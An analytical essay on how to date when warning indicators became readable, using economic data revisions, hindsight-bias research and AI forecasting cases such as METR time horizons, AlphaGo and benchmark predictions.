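# Reconstructing what was knowable when: estimating the lead time of AI indicators

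## What lead time means and when a signal becomes readable

The lead time of an indicator is how long before an event it gave warning. Economists have long measured lead times for the signs of a coming recession, and people who follow artificial intelligence now ask about the lead times of benchmark scores, computing power and other series that might move before a jump in what AI systems can do. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has a chart of how long a task models can complete. Its points go back to models from 2019, but the chart first appeared in March 2025, in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*.

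Nobody had the curve on that chart until 2025, so if it passes some worrying level at a model from 2023, anyone who looks at it today may wrongly conclude that the warning came in 2023. The curve plots the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. METR has continued measuring since, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported its latest results in November 2026.

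### Two ways to count

An indicator is a measured quantity that people watch because they expect it to change before some event of interest. Its threshold is the level at which a reading counts as a warning. Every data point has a reference date, which is the date it describes, such as the month of an unemployment survey or the day a company released a model.

A vintage is a dataset exactly as it stood on a given past date. Economists keep collections of vintages, and the one behind *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026) preserves both the first figures for US output and the later ones. A revision is a change between vintages in the value for the same model or period. For example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics first put the US unemployment rate for July 2024 at 4.3%, then changed it to 4.2% in January 2025 (*Revisions to seasonally adjusted national household survey labor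 force series*, 2025). The readable date is the first date on which a stated observer could have seen the indicator pass its threshold.

With these terms there are two lead times to calculate:

- Hindsight lead time = event date − first reference date at which the latest data show the threshold passed.
- Real-time lead time = event date − date of the first vintage that shows the threshold passed.

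In symbols, let $x_v(r)$ be the value that vintage $v$ gives for reference date $r$. Let $c$ be the threshold, $E$ the event date and $V$ the latest vintage. For an indicator that warns by rising,

$$L_{\text{hindsight}} = E - \min\{r : x_V(r) \ge c\}$$

$$L_{\text{real-time}} = E - \min\{v : x_v(r) \ge c \text{ for some } r\}$$

The first formula uses the first row with a passing value in a single table. The second uses the first table in a chronological series of old tables that has a passing value in any row. Subtracting one lead time from the other cancels $E$, so the gap between them doesn't depend on the event. This is useful for AI because the gap can be measured even though many of the events people worry about have not happened.

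Here is an invented example. A company releases a model on 1 March. A testing group publishes the model's score on 1 June. On 1 September researchers combine that score with others into an index, which they have never built before, and the index passes its threshold at this model. The event comes on 1 December. Today's table lists the model under its release date, so the hindsight lead time is nine months. Nobody could have seen the index pass anything before 1 September, and the real-time lead time is three. (Someone who had been watching the bare score, with a threshold for that, would have had six.)

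Cutting today's table off at a past date does not fix the problem. The rows up to 1 April still include the March model, with a score that had not yet been published, from an index that did not yet exist. Economists call this kind of truncated-data test pseudo- or quasi-real-time. According to *Real-Time Vintages*, the guide to the macroforecast software package, most studies that test forecasts on past data work this way and are still useful. A real-time study instead gives a model fitted in March 2010 the data snapshot from March 2010. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) warns that using data from after the forecast date may exaggerate how well a method performs.

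Hindsight lead times are common, and they are fine if clearly labelled. Employ America, a US economic policy group, tabulated how many months before or after the start of each recession three indicators each moved half a percentage point from their best level of the past year. The indicators were unemployment, job openings and employment among people of prime working age. The group notes beside the table that every calculation uses the current vintage of the data. Without that note, a reader could easily take an entry of "-3" to mean that somebody had three months' notice.

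### Warnings that later data hide

Revisions can also erase a warning that people did receive. In 2012 the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) reported a second consecutive quarter of falling output, which met the usual definition of a technical recession. Newspapers called it a double dip because the country had only recently come out of the slump of 2008–09. IBTimes UK's *ONS* gives the early estimate for the first quarter of 2012 as a fall of 0.3%. The ONS later reduced the fall to 0.1%, and Russell's (2013) *There was no double-dip recession, says ONS* reports that it changed the figure to zero on 27 June 2013. The revised data no longer showed two consecutive quarters of falling output, and so no longer showed a recession.

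A researcher who now applies the "two falling quarters" alarm to the 2013 figures will find no alarm at the start of 2012. The hindsight lead time is undefined in that case, because no reference date meets the test. Yet businesses and ministers had faced the alarm for more than a year.

The United States had a similar near miss in 2024. The economist Claudia Sahm's rule signals the start of a recession when the three-month average of unemployment is at least 0.50 percentage points above its lowest value in the previous 12 months. Sahm's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* gives a reading of 0.53 for July 2024, based on the unemployment figures available that month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics later cut the July rate by a tenth of a point, which lowers the three-month average by a thirtieth of a point. If the previous year's low stays the same, the reading falls to 0.50, which just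 meets the threshold, and another cut of that size would have removed the signal.

Alarms that disappear when the data are revised matter for judging an indicator's reliability as well as its timing. Some of them will have been false alarms, and a test on revised data does not count them.

### Where the gap comes from

The gap between a reference date and a readable date has five main sources.

1. Measurement delay. Somebody has to run the test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes what this takes for one model: about 1,000 runs, six for each task, then automatic and human checks for runs in which the model cheated. The runs alone should need about a day, but things break, and the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks. METR skips some models entirely.
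2. Publication delay. A finished figure may sit unpublished. METR releases an estimate once the model is public and METR can stand behind the number, and it acknowledges that the wait can be significant.
3. Later correction. The Bureau of Labor Statistics re-estimates its seasonal adjustments every year and revises the previous five years of data, so a year's unemployment figures generally go through five revisions before they are final.
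4. Later invention of the indicator. Sahm created her rule in 2019. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* reports that in all nine recessions since 1960 the rule had triggered by the fourth month, with one trigger, in November 1976, that no recession accompanied or followed. It is a good record, but eight of those recessions came before the rule existed. Sahm's real-time series deals with revisions to the unemployment rate. It can't deal with this.
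5. Later choice of threshold. On a series that keeps rising, a lower threshold always gives a longer hindsight lead time. METR's first chart had the time horizon doubling about every seven months. Someone who already knows when the event happened, and who settles on a threshold of two hours instead of four, therefore gains seven months of apparent warning without any new evidence.

In the invented example, measurement and publication account for the three months from March to June, and creating the index accounts for the three from June to September.

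With a doubling time of seven months, a correction that divides every value in the series by $k$ delays the date at which the trend passes a fixed threshold by about $7\log_2 k$ months. METR reassured readers in 2025 that even if its measurements were off by a factor of ten, the forecast arrival of a given capability would shift by only about two years. That shift is tolerable in a forecast that runs to the end of the decade, but it is more than twice as long as a claimed lead time of nine months.

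### Available, readable, acted upon

When someone says after the fact that "the signs were there", they may mean that the figure existed, that a particular person could see it, or that someone understood it in time. One of these can be true without the others all being true. A figure is available to an observer who can get hold of it, but the signal is readable only once that observer also has the indicator and the threshold that turn the figure into a warning. Lead time doesn't measure whether anyone then drew the conclusion and acted on it.

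The date when a signal becomes readable depends on the observer, which is why the definition requires the observer to be stated. For example, on 5 November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarised the main finding that capabilities at the company improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the twelve months before. The measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. Anthropic's staff could presumably follow the index as it moved, and METR's investigators saw it during their work. Outsiders got the assessment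 in November, after Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The threshold also has its own date. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, uses the phrase "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The version that took effect in July 2026 defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as the plausible cause. Anyone who applies that definition to growth in late 2025 is using a threshold that took effect months after the growth began.

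People also disagreed about whether the indicator had passed its threshold. In a stock-market filing that same week, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, thought it looked as if Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's error range was wide enough to allow both views. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated a speed-up of about two times and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. An observer who goes by the central estimate sees a warning here, while one who wants the whole range above the threshold has to wait. Dating when a signal became readable therefore requires a rule about uncertainty as well as an observer, and I expect the choice of rule to shift many AI readings by months.

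Lifland and colleagues, who forecast AI progress at the AI Futures Project, brought their dates forward on 10 November, only five days after METR published. Readers can also give public data too little weight, as Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026 she used METR's public series to forecast the longest time horizon at the end of the year. The record then was about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20. She knew that growth might recently have sped up, so she raised her median guess to 24. By early March METR had estimated about 12 hours, with a wide 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, for a model released only two and a half months after the previous record holder. Cotra judged her forecast much too conservative, which means she had adjusted too little for the possible speed-up.

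An observer may also read an alarm correctly and decide not to believe it. When the Sahm rule triggered on 2 August 2024, *This recession indicator is flashing red* (Daniel, 2024) quoted Sahm herself as saying that "this time really could be different".

### Dating the event

Both formulas start from the event date, which can be as hard to determine as the date of the warning. For US recessions, the standard dates come from a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research. *Real-time Prediction of the Great Recession and the Covid-19 Recession* (Chung, 2023) lists the committee's turning points since 1980 and the dates it announced them, which were 4 to 21 months later. In December 2008, the committee announced that the peak before the Great Recession had occurred in December 2007. A warning in June 2008 would therefore have a lead time of minus six months if the event is dated to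 the peak, or plus six months if it is dated to the announcement.

Chung notes that the committee has not changed its dates after announcing them. But Britain's double-dip recession, which was an outcome to be predicted as well as a warning, disappeared when the data were revised. The macroforecast guide lets users score forecasts against either the first published outcome or the latest one, and tells them to choose before running the test.

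AI events are often vaguer than recessions. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023), the forecaster Misha Yagudin recalls at least five different working definitions of "human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI)". A lead time measured to one of them may be years off for another. Lifland and colleagues use a narrower event, the "Superhuman AI Researcher", which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This event is much easier to argue about precisely, but a company could reach it months before anyone outside knew. Anyone estimating lead time would therefore still have to specify whether the event is the change inside the company or the first public evidence of it.

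## Hindsight bias, from Pearl Harbor to histories of AI

Anyone who measures the lead time to a past event already knows that it happened, and this can affect which indicator they choose, where they put the threshold and how obvious the warning seems. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after it happens than one would have beforehand. Research on it grew partly out of a book about the attack on Pearl Harbor.

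### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

Japan's attack on the US fleet at Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941 took American commanders by surprise, although the United States could read Japanese codes. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter set out to explain how a country with so many warnings could be so unprepared. She used "signals" for the clues that pointed to the attack and "noise" for the many clues that pointed elsewhere or nowhere.

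The intelligence before Pearl Harbor was very noisy. According to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, some of it made Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines look like the target, earlier false alarms had lowered America's guard, and planners struggled to believe Japan would start a war it could not hope to win.

In September 1941 Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships lay in each. American codebreakers had a translation by 9 October. Japan was also collecting reports on ships at Manila, Panama and ports on the US west coast. The Honolulu message looks like preparation for an air raid to a reader today, and counting from its translation to the attack gives a lead time of about two months. But an officer would have needed a rule in October that separated this message from those about other ports to have had that lead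 time in practice.

"After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear," Wohlstetter wrote. She concluded that no amount of intelligence would remove the uncertainty, so plans have to work despite it.

### What knowing the outcome does to a judgement

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff turned Wohlstetter's argument, which was based on one historical case, into an experiment for his doctorate. In *Hindsight bias*, his introduction to some of his papers, he calls her book a strong influence and credits it with showing how the bias led people to blame the naval commander, Husband Kimmel, and President Roosevelt for missing signals that were buried in noise.

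For Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), students in Israel read about 150 words on a war they were unlikely to know, which the British in India began against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. The passage gave grounds for expecting either side to win. The Gurkhas had only some 12,000 men, but they fought well and the mountains suited their raids. One group read just this. Four other groups read the same passage plus a sentence reporting how the war ended, with a different ending for each group, so three of the four endings were false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage. These are the averages for the English-speaking students, about 20 to a group:

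| Outcome | No ending reported | This ending reported |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The British did win, but the false endings also raised the estimates, by about 15 to 17 percentage points. Fischhoff repeated the experiment with other students and three more events: a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. The reported ending was judged more likely in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 points.

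The students also rated how much each fact in the passage had mattered, on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Among Hebrew-speaking students, those who knew no ending rated it 4.28 on average, those who believed the British had won rated it 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. So the ending changed which facts looked like signals. Someone who picks out an AI indicator in 2026 because it "obviously" mattered in 2023 is making a similar rating, also with knowledge of what happened next.

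Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helped. When Fischhoff asked new students to answer as if they did not know what had happened, the average shift was still 9.2 points. When he asked others to guess the answers of students who didn't know, it was 8.7. This second task is much like judging what a reasonable observer could have seen at some past date.

### Remembered forecasts

In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) compared people's memories of their predictions with the predictions they had written down. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked students to estimate the probability of 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. After the trips, they unexpectedly asked the students to recall those numbers, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten. The students then marked which outcomes they thought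 had occurred.

For events they believed had happened, most students remembered numbers that were too high more often than numbers that were too low. This was true of 67% of students after two weeks and 84% after three to six months, though the groups were small and the difference between the two percentages is on the edge of statistical significance. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% remembered numbers that were too low more often than numbers that were too high.

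The students' memory errors made past events seem less surprising than they had been. Of the events to which students had originally given no chance, 10% happened, but they remembered giving almost everything that happened at least a 30% chance. Fischhoff and Beyth worried that someone who does not remember being surprised has little reason to forecast differently next time. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence later described the experiment for intelligence analysts.

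Hindsight bias matters for dating AI warnings because much of the evidence about who expected what comes from interviews and recollections. A researcher's account in 2026 of what they expected in 2022 is weak evidence of when they saw a signal, and an email from 2022 is much better evidence.

### How large the bias is

The average effect of hindsight bias is modest. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which it described as small. It estimated that the bias might change the decisions of at most 7 to 27% of people, depending on the task and the information. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 results from 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. The two results are similar, because a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about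 0.35 standard deviations when the two groups compared are the same size. If judgements follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.39 means that about 65% of people who know the outcome give it a higher probability than the typical person who does not.

Replications of Fischhoff's own experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success from 2021, with 890 participants and an effect size of 0.60, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. Two failures do not outweigh 95 pooled studies, but the effects vary too much for anyone to correct a recollection by subtracting 10.8 points from it.

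Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, divide the bias into three parts: misremembering one's own forecast, believing that the outcome was inevitable, and believing that one could have foreseen it. The first can occur without the other two. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants remembered their expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, yet rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had before it happened. An AI researcher who says "nobody saw this coming" may therefore still be misremembering their own forecast.

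### Bias or learning?

People should sometimes change their minds about how likely an event was. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. Someone draws a ball four times, putting it back each time, and gets two red and two blue. The chance that the fifth ball will be blue is 50%. It is blue, so it is now reasonable to think that the urn holds more blue balls than red. If every mix was equally likely at the start, the probability of drawing blue is now 4/7, or about 57%. It would be a mistake to claim that 57% was the right answer before the fifth draw.

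Fischhoff conceded that some of the shift in his experiments could reflect learning of this kind, because nobody can say what the correct probability of a British victory was. Ulrich Hoffrage, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer went further in *Hindsight Bias: A By-Product of Knowledge Updating?* (2000). Suppose someone is unsure whether cake or pie contains more cholesterol, so they choose based on a vague belief about which has more saturated fat. When they learn the answer, they revise that belief to fit. If they are later asked for their original choice and have forgotten it, they work it out again from the revised belief and get closer to the truth than they did the first time. This model accounted for about 75% of the cases in which people's choices shifted, including shifts away from the right answer.

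On this account, the bias is a side effect of updating memory with new knowledge, which is usually useful, but the resulting recollection is still wrong. Roese and Vohs say that later knowledge should inform current and future decisions but can mislead people when they judge someone who did not have it. In their hypothetical example, a physician sees a tumour on a recent X-ray and testifies that a colleague should have spotted it on an earlier one that looked fine.

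Likewise, if an indicator such as a benchmark turns out to have moved before an important change in AI, analysts have good reason to watch it from then on, but not to count its earlier movement as a warning.

### What reduces the bias

According to Roese and Vohs, the one consistently effective remedy is to have people explain how things could have turned out differently. They describe a 1988 experiment in which physicians who gave a reason for each of several possible diagnoses showed less hindsight bias than colleagues who did not, though some bias remained. Two or three alternatives are enough. People who struggle to think of more may conclude from the difficulty that nothing else could have happened.

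Expertise does not reliably protect against hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among experts, but Guilbault and colleagues, who included more studies and defined expertise more strictly, found no relation. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, training people to judge their own performance did not help either. Participants with and without the training remembered their earlier confidence as closer to their actual results than it had been.

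Even considering the opposite, the remedy that works, may not recover a person's original judgement. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two ways in which it might help. People may split the difference between two possibilities, or they may feel less certain and move towards the middle. Either would make an estimate more moderate without restoring the number the person had in mind in 2022.

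Two other experiments came closer to that. Hoffrage and colleagues found that the bias shrank when they helped people retrieve what they had known before learning the answer. Wu, Shimojo and colleagues, in *Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias*, asked people whether blurred photographs contained a human. Others, who had seen the sharp versions, overestimated how well those people would do, but they did so less after seeing where the first group had directed their eyes. For AI forecasts, the nearest thing is a document with a date on it. (A language model playing a forecaster from 2014 is a poor substitute, since its training data include what happened next.)

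### Go

The board game Go was for decades a standard example of something computers did badly. In May 2014, Alan Levinovitz wrote about it for Wired in *The Mystery of Go, the Ancient Game That Computers Still Can't Win*. He interviewed Rémi Coulom, whose program Crazy Stone had just beaten a professional who gave it a four-stone head start. Coulom guessed that it might take ten years for a program to beat a top player without a head start, and said he did not like making predictions.

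It took less than two years. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, won all five games against Fan Hui, the European champion. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one.

The win over Fan Hui was a warning about the match with Lee, and its lead time depends on whether one counts from the games or from their announcement. The game records date the win to October, five months before the match. But DeepMind announced the result only on 27 January 2016, which gave outsiders, including Lee, six weeks' notice. After the announcement, Lee still predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1.

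The trend in computer Go may have given an earlier warning. Miles Brundage, who was then studying AI policy, argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) that AlphaGo was less of a break with the past than it seemed. He pointed to the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita, who had extended the trend in 2011 and projected superhuman play in about four years. Brundage acknowledged that progress had slowed after 2011, but he doubted that extrapolations from the following years would have put superhuman play ten or more years away.

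In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that Go programs had been gaining about one dan, a step in the ranking of players, each year, and that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade. Yamashita and Bostrom had both extended the trend, but they arrived at dates about ten years apart. Anyone who cites Yamashita today as proof that people could have seen the win coming has to explain why an observer in 2014 should have trusted his forecast over Bostrom's.

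A more specific signal came in December 2014, when Chris Maddison, Aja Huang, Ilya Sutskever and David Silver reported a neural network that chose the expert's move in 55% of positions. Without searching ahead, it won 97% of its games against GnuGo, an older program. Huang and Silver went on to lead the work on AlphaGo, and in a history of that project the paper looks like an obvious turning point. But a reader at the time also knew that researchers had been trying neural networks on Go since the 1990s without producing a strong player.

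Coulom made his guess seven months before that paper appeared, so it can't show whether a careful reader of the paper could have predicted Lee's defeat. Histories that set an expert's old quotation beside a later triumph often have this problem, because some of the best evidence may have arrived in between.

People who describe an event as a surprise also select their evidence. DeepMind's 2016 paper in Nature described AlphaGo's victory as a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away. Coulom had said maybe ten years, but Yamashita's trend line had pointed to 2015.

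### Forecasts for MATH and MMLU

The Go forecasts were remarks to a journalist and passages in books. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, arranged a more systematic test. Through the forecasting company Hypermind, he paid for predictions of the best score on several AI benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks were for language models: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects.

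Steinhardt reported the first results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). The forecasters had predicted a best score of 12.7% on MATH, but the actual best was 50.3%, just below the 52% they had expected for 2025. On MMLU they had predicted 57.1%, and the best score was 67.5%. Steinhardt added that he had expected slower progress than the forecasters had. Progress was slower than forecast, however, on a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberate tampering.

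The size of the forecasting error on MATH depends on a single day. Google published Minerva's score of 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due. If Google had published it a day later, the same people's forecasts, based on the same reasoning, would have looked much more accurate in the official record.

They also probably didn't overlook much. In August 2021 MATH was only a few months old and the best score was 6.9%, so there was hardly any trend to extend. The benchmark's creators had written that simply making models larger would be an impractical route to strong mathematical reasoning if scaling trends continued. Besides its size, Minerva relied on methods such as extra training on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, written-out reasoning steps, and a vote among many attempted answers. Without the vote it scored 33.6%. The papers that popularized the reasoning steps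 and the voting came out in January and March 2022.

Those two papers were early signs of the jump, and a history of AI mathematics could easily list them that way. But they came out five and seven months after the forecasts, so the forecasters could not have used them. The forecasters could only have allowed more room for unknown improvements.

### Scoring the forecasts of 2025 and 2026

Most forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events up to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and they were only slightly so.

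Todd, a writer on AI, included his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, and models reached 53% a year earlier. He did better on METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. Most forecasters expected it to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April, while his forecast of six hours looked on track.

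He gives two main reasons for his misses, and they have different implications for the evidence. The first is that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts about halfway between it and the older, slower trend. The data did not yet show which trend would continue, so an observer could interpret them correctly and still make a wrong forecast.

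The other reason is that he misjudged the shape of benchmark curves. A rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the odds of a correct answer, and he had been treating it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. Here the data were public and he drew the wrong conclusion from them. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025. Someone who counts his forecasts without reading the explanations would see only a run of numbers that were too low. (The explanations are retrospective, of course, and so open to hindsight bias themselves.)

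Some of the errors on Todd's list are also the same mistake counted several times. If the faster trend continues, everyone who expected the slower one is likely to be wrong about both mathematics and programming.

The result also depends on whose forecasts are scored. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers what its compilers consider the loudest public predictions. By August 2026, five of its 12 predictions had been settled. Only one had come true, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four were too optimistic, including Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. A reader of the ledger would conclude that people overestimate AI, whereas a reader of Todd would conclude that they underestimate it. The ledger is weak evidence about forecasters in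 general, because it has only five settled cases and they were chosen for their loudness, but it does give some reason to be wary of predictions that make headlines.

Some careful forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted that models would reach 85% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that the best actual score was 74.5%. Respondents to a separate forecasting survey predicted 88% by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81%.

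Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, also show that even a written forecast can be hard to grade. In February 2026 they estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and by July, with more data, they put it nearer 75%. For time horizons, the result depended on which version of the forecast they used. The graph they had originally shared contained an error, and actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as that curve but 1.04 times as fast as a central run of the model behind it. Part of the apparent shortfall in how much AI was speeding up research arose because they had lowered their starting estimate, for early 2025.

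### What a missed forecast proves

Forecast records like these are much better evidence of what people concluded than of what the data would have allowed them to conclude. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI would first solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The survey shows that the experts as a group did not expect this, but not whether they ignored evidence, misread it or never had it.

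Choosing between these explanations requires taking the data available in December 2024 and applying a rule that does not use the outcome. If the rule gives a warning, the experts missed a readable signal. If several sensible rules disagree, as the extrapolations for Go did, the signal was ambiguous, and it would be unfair to say the experts should have known.

Correct forecasts need the same care. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt may have seen something that others missed, but when many people make predictions, some will be right by chance. If 50 people guess independently and each has a 5% chance of being right, the probability that at least one is right is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. Real forecasters copy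 one another, which lowers that figure, but there are far more than 50 of them, and historians usually find the successful one by searching backwards from the event.

Collecting all of Schmidt's other forecasts from the same period, not only the ones that came true, would help to tell skill from luck. His reasons would also help, if he wrote them down in July 2025 and they were based on something others could have checked that month.

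## Economists begin to keep old versions of their data

Economists have long known that the result of a test can change when revised data are replaced with the figures available at the time. Stark and Croushore (2001), in *Forecasting with a Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, cite a 1969 study by Rosanne Cole, who found that using preliminary instead of revised figures doubled the error of certain forecasts. But the old figures were scattered through decades of printed bulletins, and most people who tested a forecasting method used the newest data they had. Around 1990, a few economists began to rebuild the old tables.

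### Why the figures change

Government statisticians publish early because people want the figures, then correct them as more information comes in. The first estimate of US gross domestic product (GDP), the economy's total output, comes out about a month after the quarter ends. *Data revisions and real-time forecasting* (Clements and Galvão, 2019) reports that about a quarter of the components in that estimate are extrapolations, and that 13% still are in the third estimate, two months later. Tax records and business censuses take a year or more to arrive. *A Funny Thing Happened On the Way to the Data Bank* (Croushore and Stark, 2000) gives the timetable for the first quarter of 2000. The government published a figure on 27 April and revised it in May, June and July, with further revisions due in each of the next three Julys.

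Employment figures change for similar reasons. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts jobs by surveying employers every month, and some reply late. It revises each month's count in each of the next two months, and once a year it adjusts the series to match tax records that cover nearly every job.

Seasonal adjustment also causes revisions. Shops hire extra staff every December, so statisticians subtract the usual December rise from the employment figures. They estimate that rise from several years of data, so a new December can change the adjusted figures for earlier ones even if the raw counts stay the same. The newest figures are the most likely to change, because there are no later years to compare them with. The downward revision to the US unemployment rate for July 2024 came from seasonal adjustment.

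Definitions and methods change too. In 1996 the government stopped valuing output at the prices of a single fixed year, a method that gave too much weight to computers, whose prices had been falling fast. Largely because of this change, the estimated growth of business investment in the early 1990s fell from 5.7% a year in the 1995 data to 2.7% in the 1999 data. In October 1999 the government began to treat software bought by businesses as an investment instead of an office expense, and that month's revisions raised average growth over the previous two decades.

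Comparing only the first and latest figures can hide most of the revisions made in between. Croushore and Stark tracked the published estimates of US output growth for the first quarter of 1977. The first estimate was 5.2%. Revisions raised it to 9.6% in 1981 and lowered it to 5.6% in 1986, and in 2000 it stood at 5.0%.

### Testing the leading index on the figures of the day

The US composite leading index combines about ten monthly series that tend to turn before the whole economy does, such as factory working hours, building permits and share prices. The Commerce Department began publishing it in 1968, and The Conference Board, a business research group, took it over in 1995. Newspapers reported the index the day it was released, and many people saw a decline in it as a sign of a coming recession.

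Most tests of the index used its final, revised values. In *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index* (1991), Francis Diebold and Glenn Rudebusch used the values available when each forecast would have been made. They fitted an equation to the data up to a given month, made a forecast, then moved forward and repeated the process. For a companion study, *Turning point prediction with the composite leading index* (1991), they assembled a data set of more than 70,000 entries, with every preliminary, revised and final estimate of the index since 1968.

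They found that its forecasts were substantially worse in real time. Stark and Croushore wrote that in real time the leading indicators "neither indicate, nor lead!" *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Real-Time Data* (Heij, van Dijk and Groenen, 2009) summarises the result for industrial production, the output of factories, mines and utilities. The index helped a lot with revised data, but with the data available at the time its usefulness "evaporates completely", and an equation that used only past production was often the best.

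Two economists at The Conference Board later measured a similar gap. McGuckin and Ozyildirim (2003), in *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index*, extended Diebold and Rudebusch's vintages to 2002, but they predicted a different series, the Board's index of current conditions, which combines employment, income, sales and industrial production. They first predicted it from its own past, using 36 versions of the equation, and then added the leading index. The average squared error fell by these amounts:

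| Period of forecasts | Adding the revised index | Adding the index as published |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–2002 | 34% | 8% |
| 1968–1988 | 37% | 8% |
| 1989–2002 | 20% | 10% |

(For 1968–88 the paper's text gives 31% instead of 37%. It starts from an error of 10.035 where the paper's own table has 10.935, and only the larger number is consistent with the average for the whole period.)

Over the whole period, about three-quarters of the apparent improvement came from figures that nobody had at the time.

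Better inputs only partly explain why a revised index looks good. Diebold and Rudebusch also pointed out that its publishers had updated the weights and added or dropped components after the fact to make the index a better leading indicator. A revised index applies the new formula to old years too, so its values for 1973 may come from components chosen by people who knew that a recession had begun that year.

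McGuckin and Ozyildirim disagreed that reselection explained the gap. They wrote that most changes to the list came from discontinued series, better data and new research. In 1996, for example, The Conference Board dropped an index of materials prices that had deteriorated and added the difference between long-term and short-term interest rates. The two economists acknowledged that the new list removed two false alarms from the index's history, and that they could not rule out some fitting to the past.

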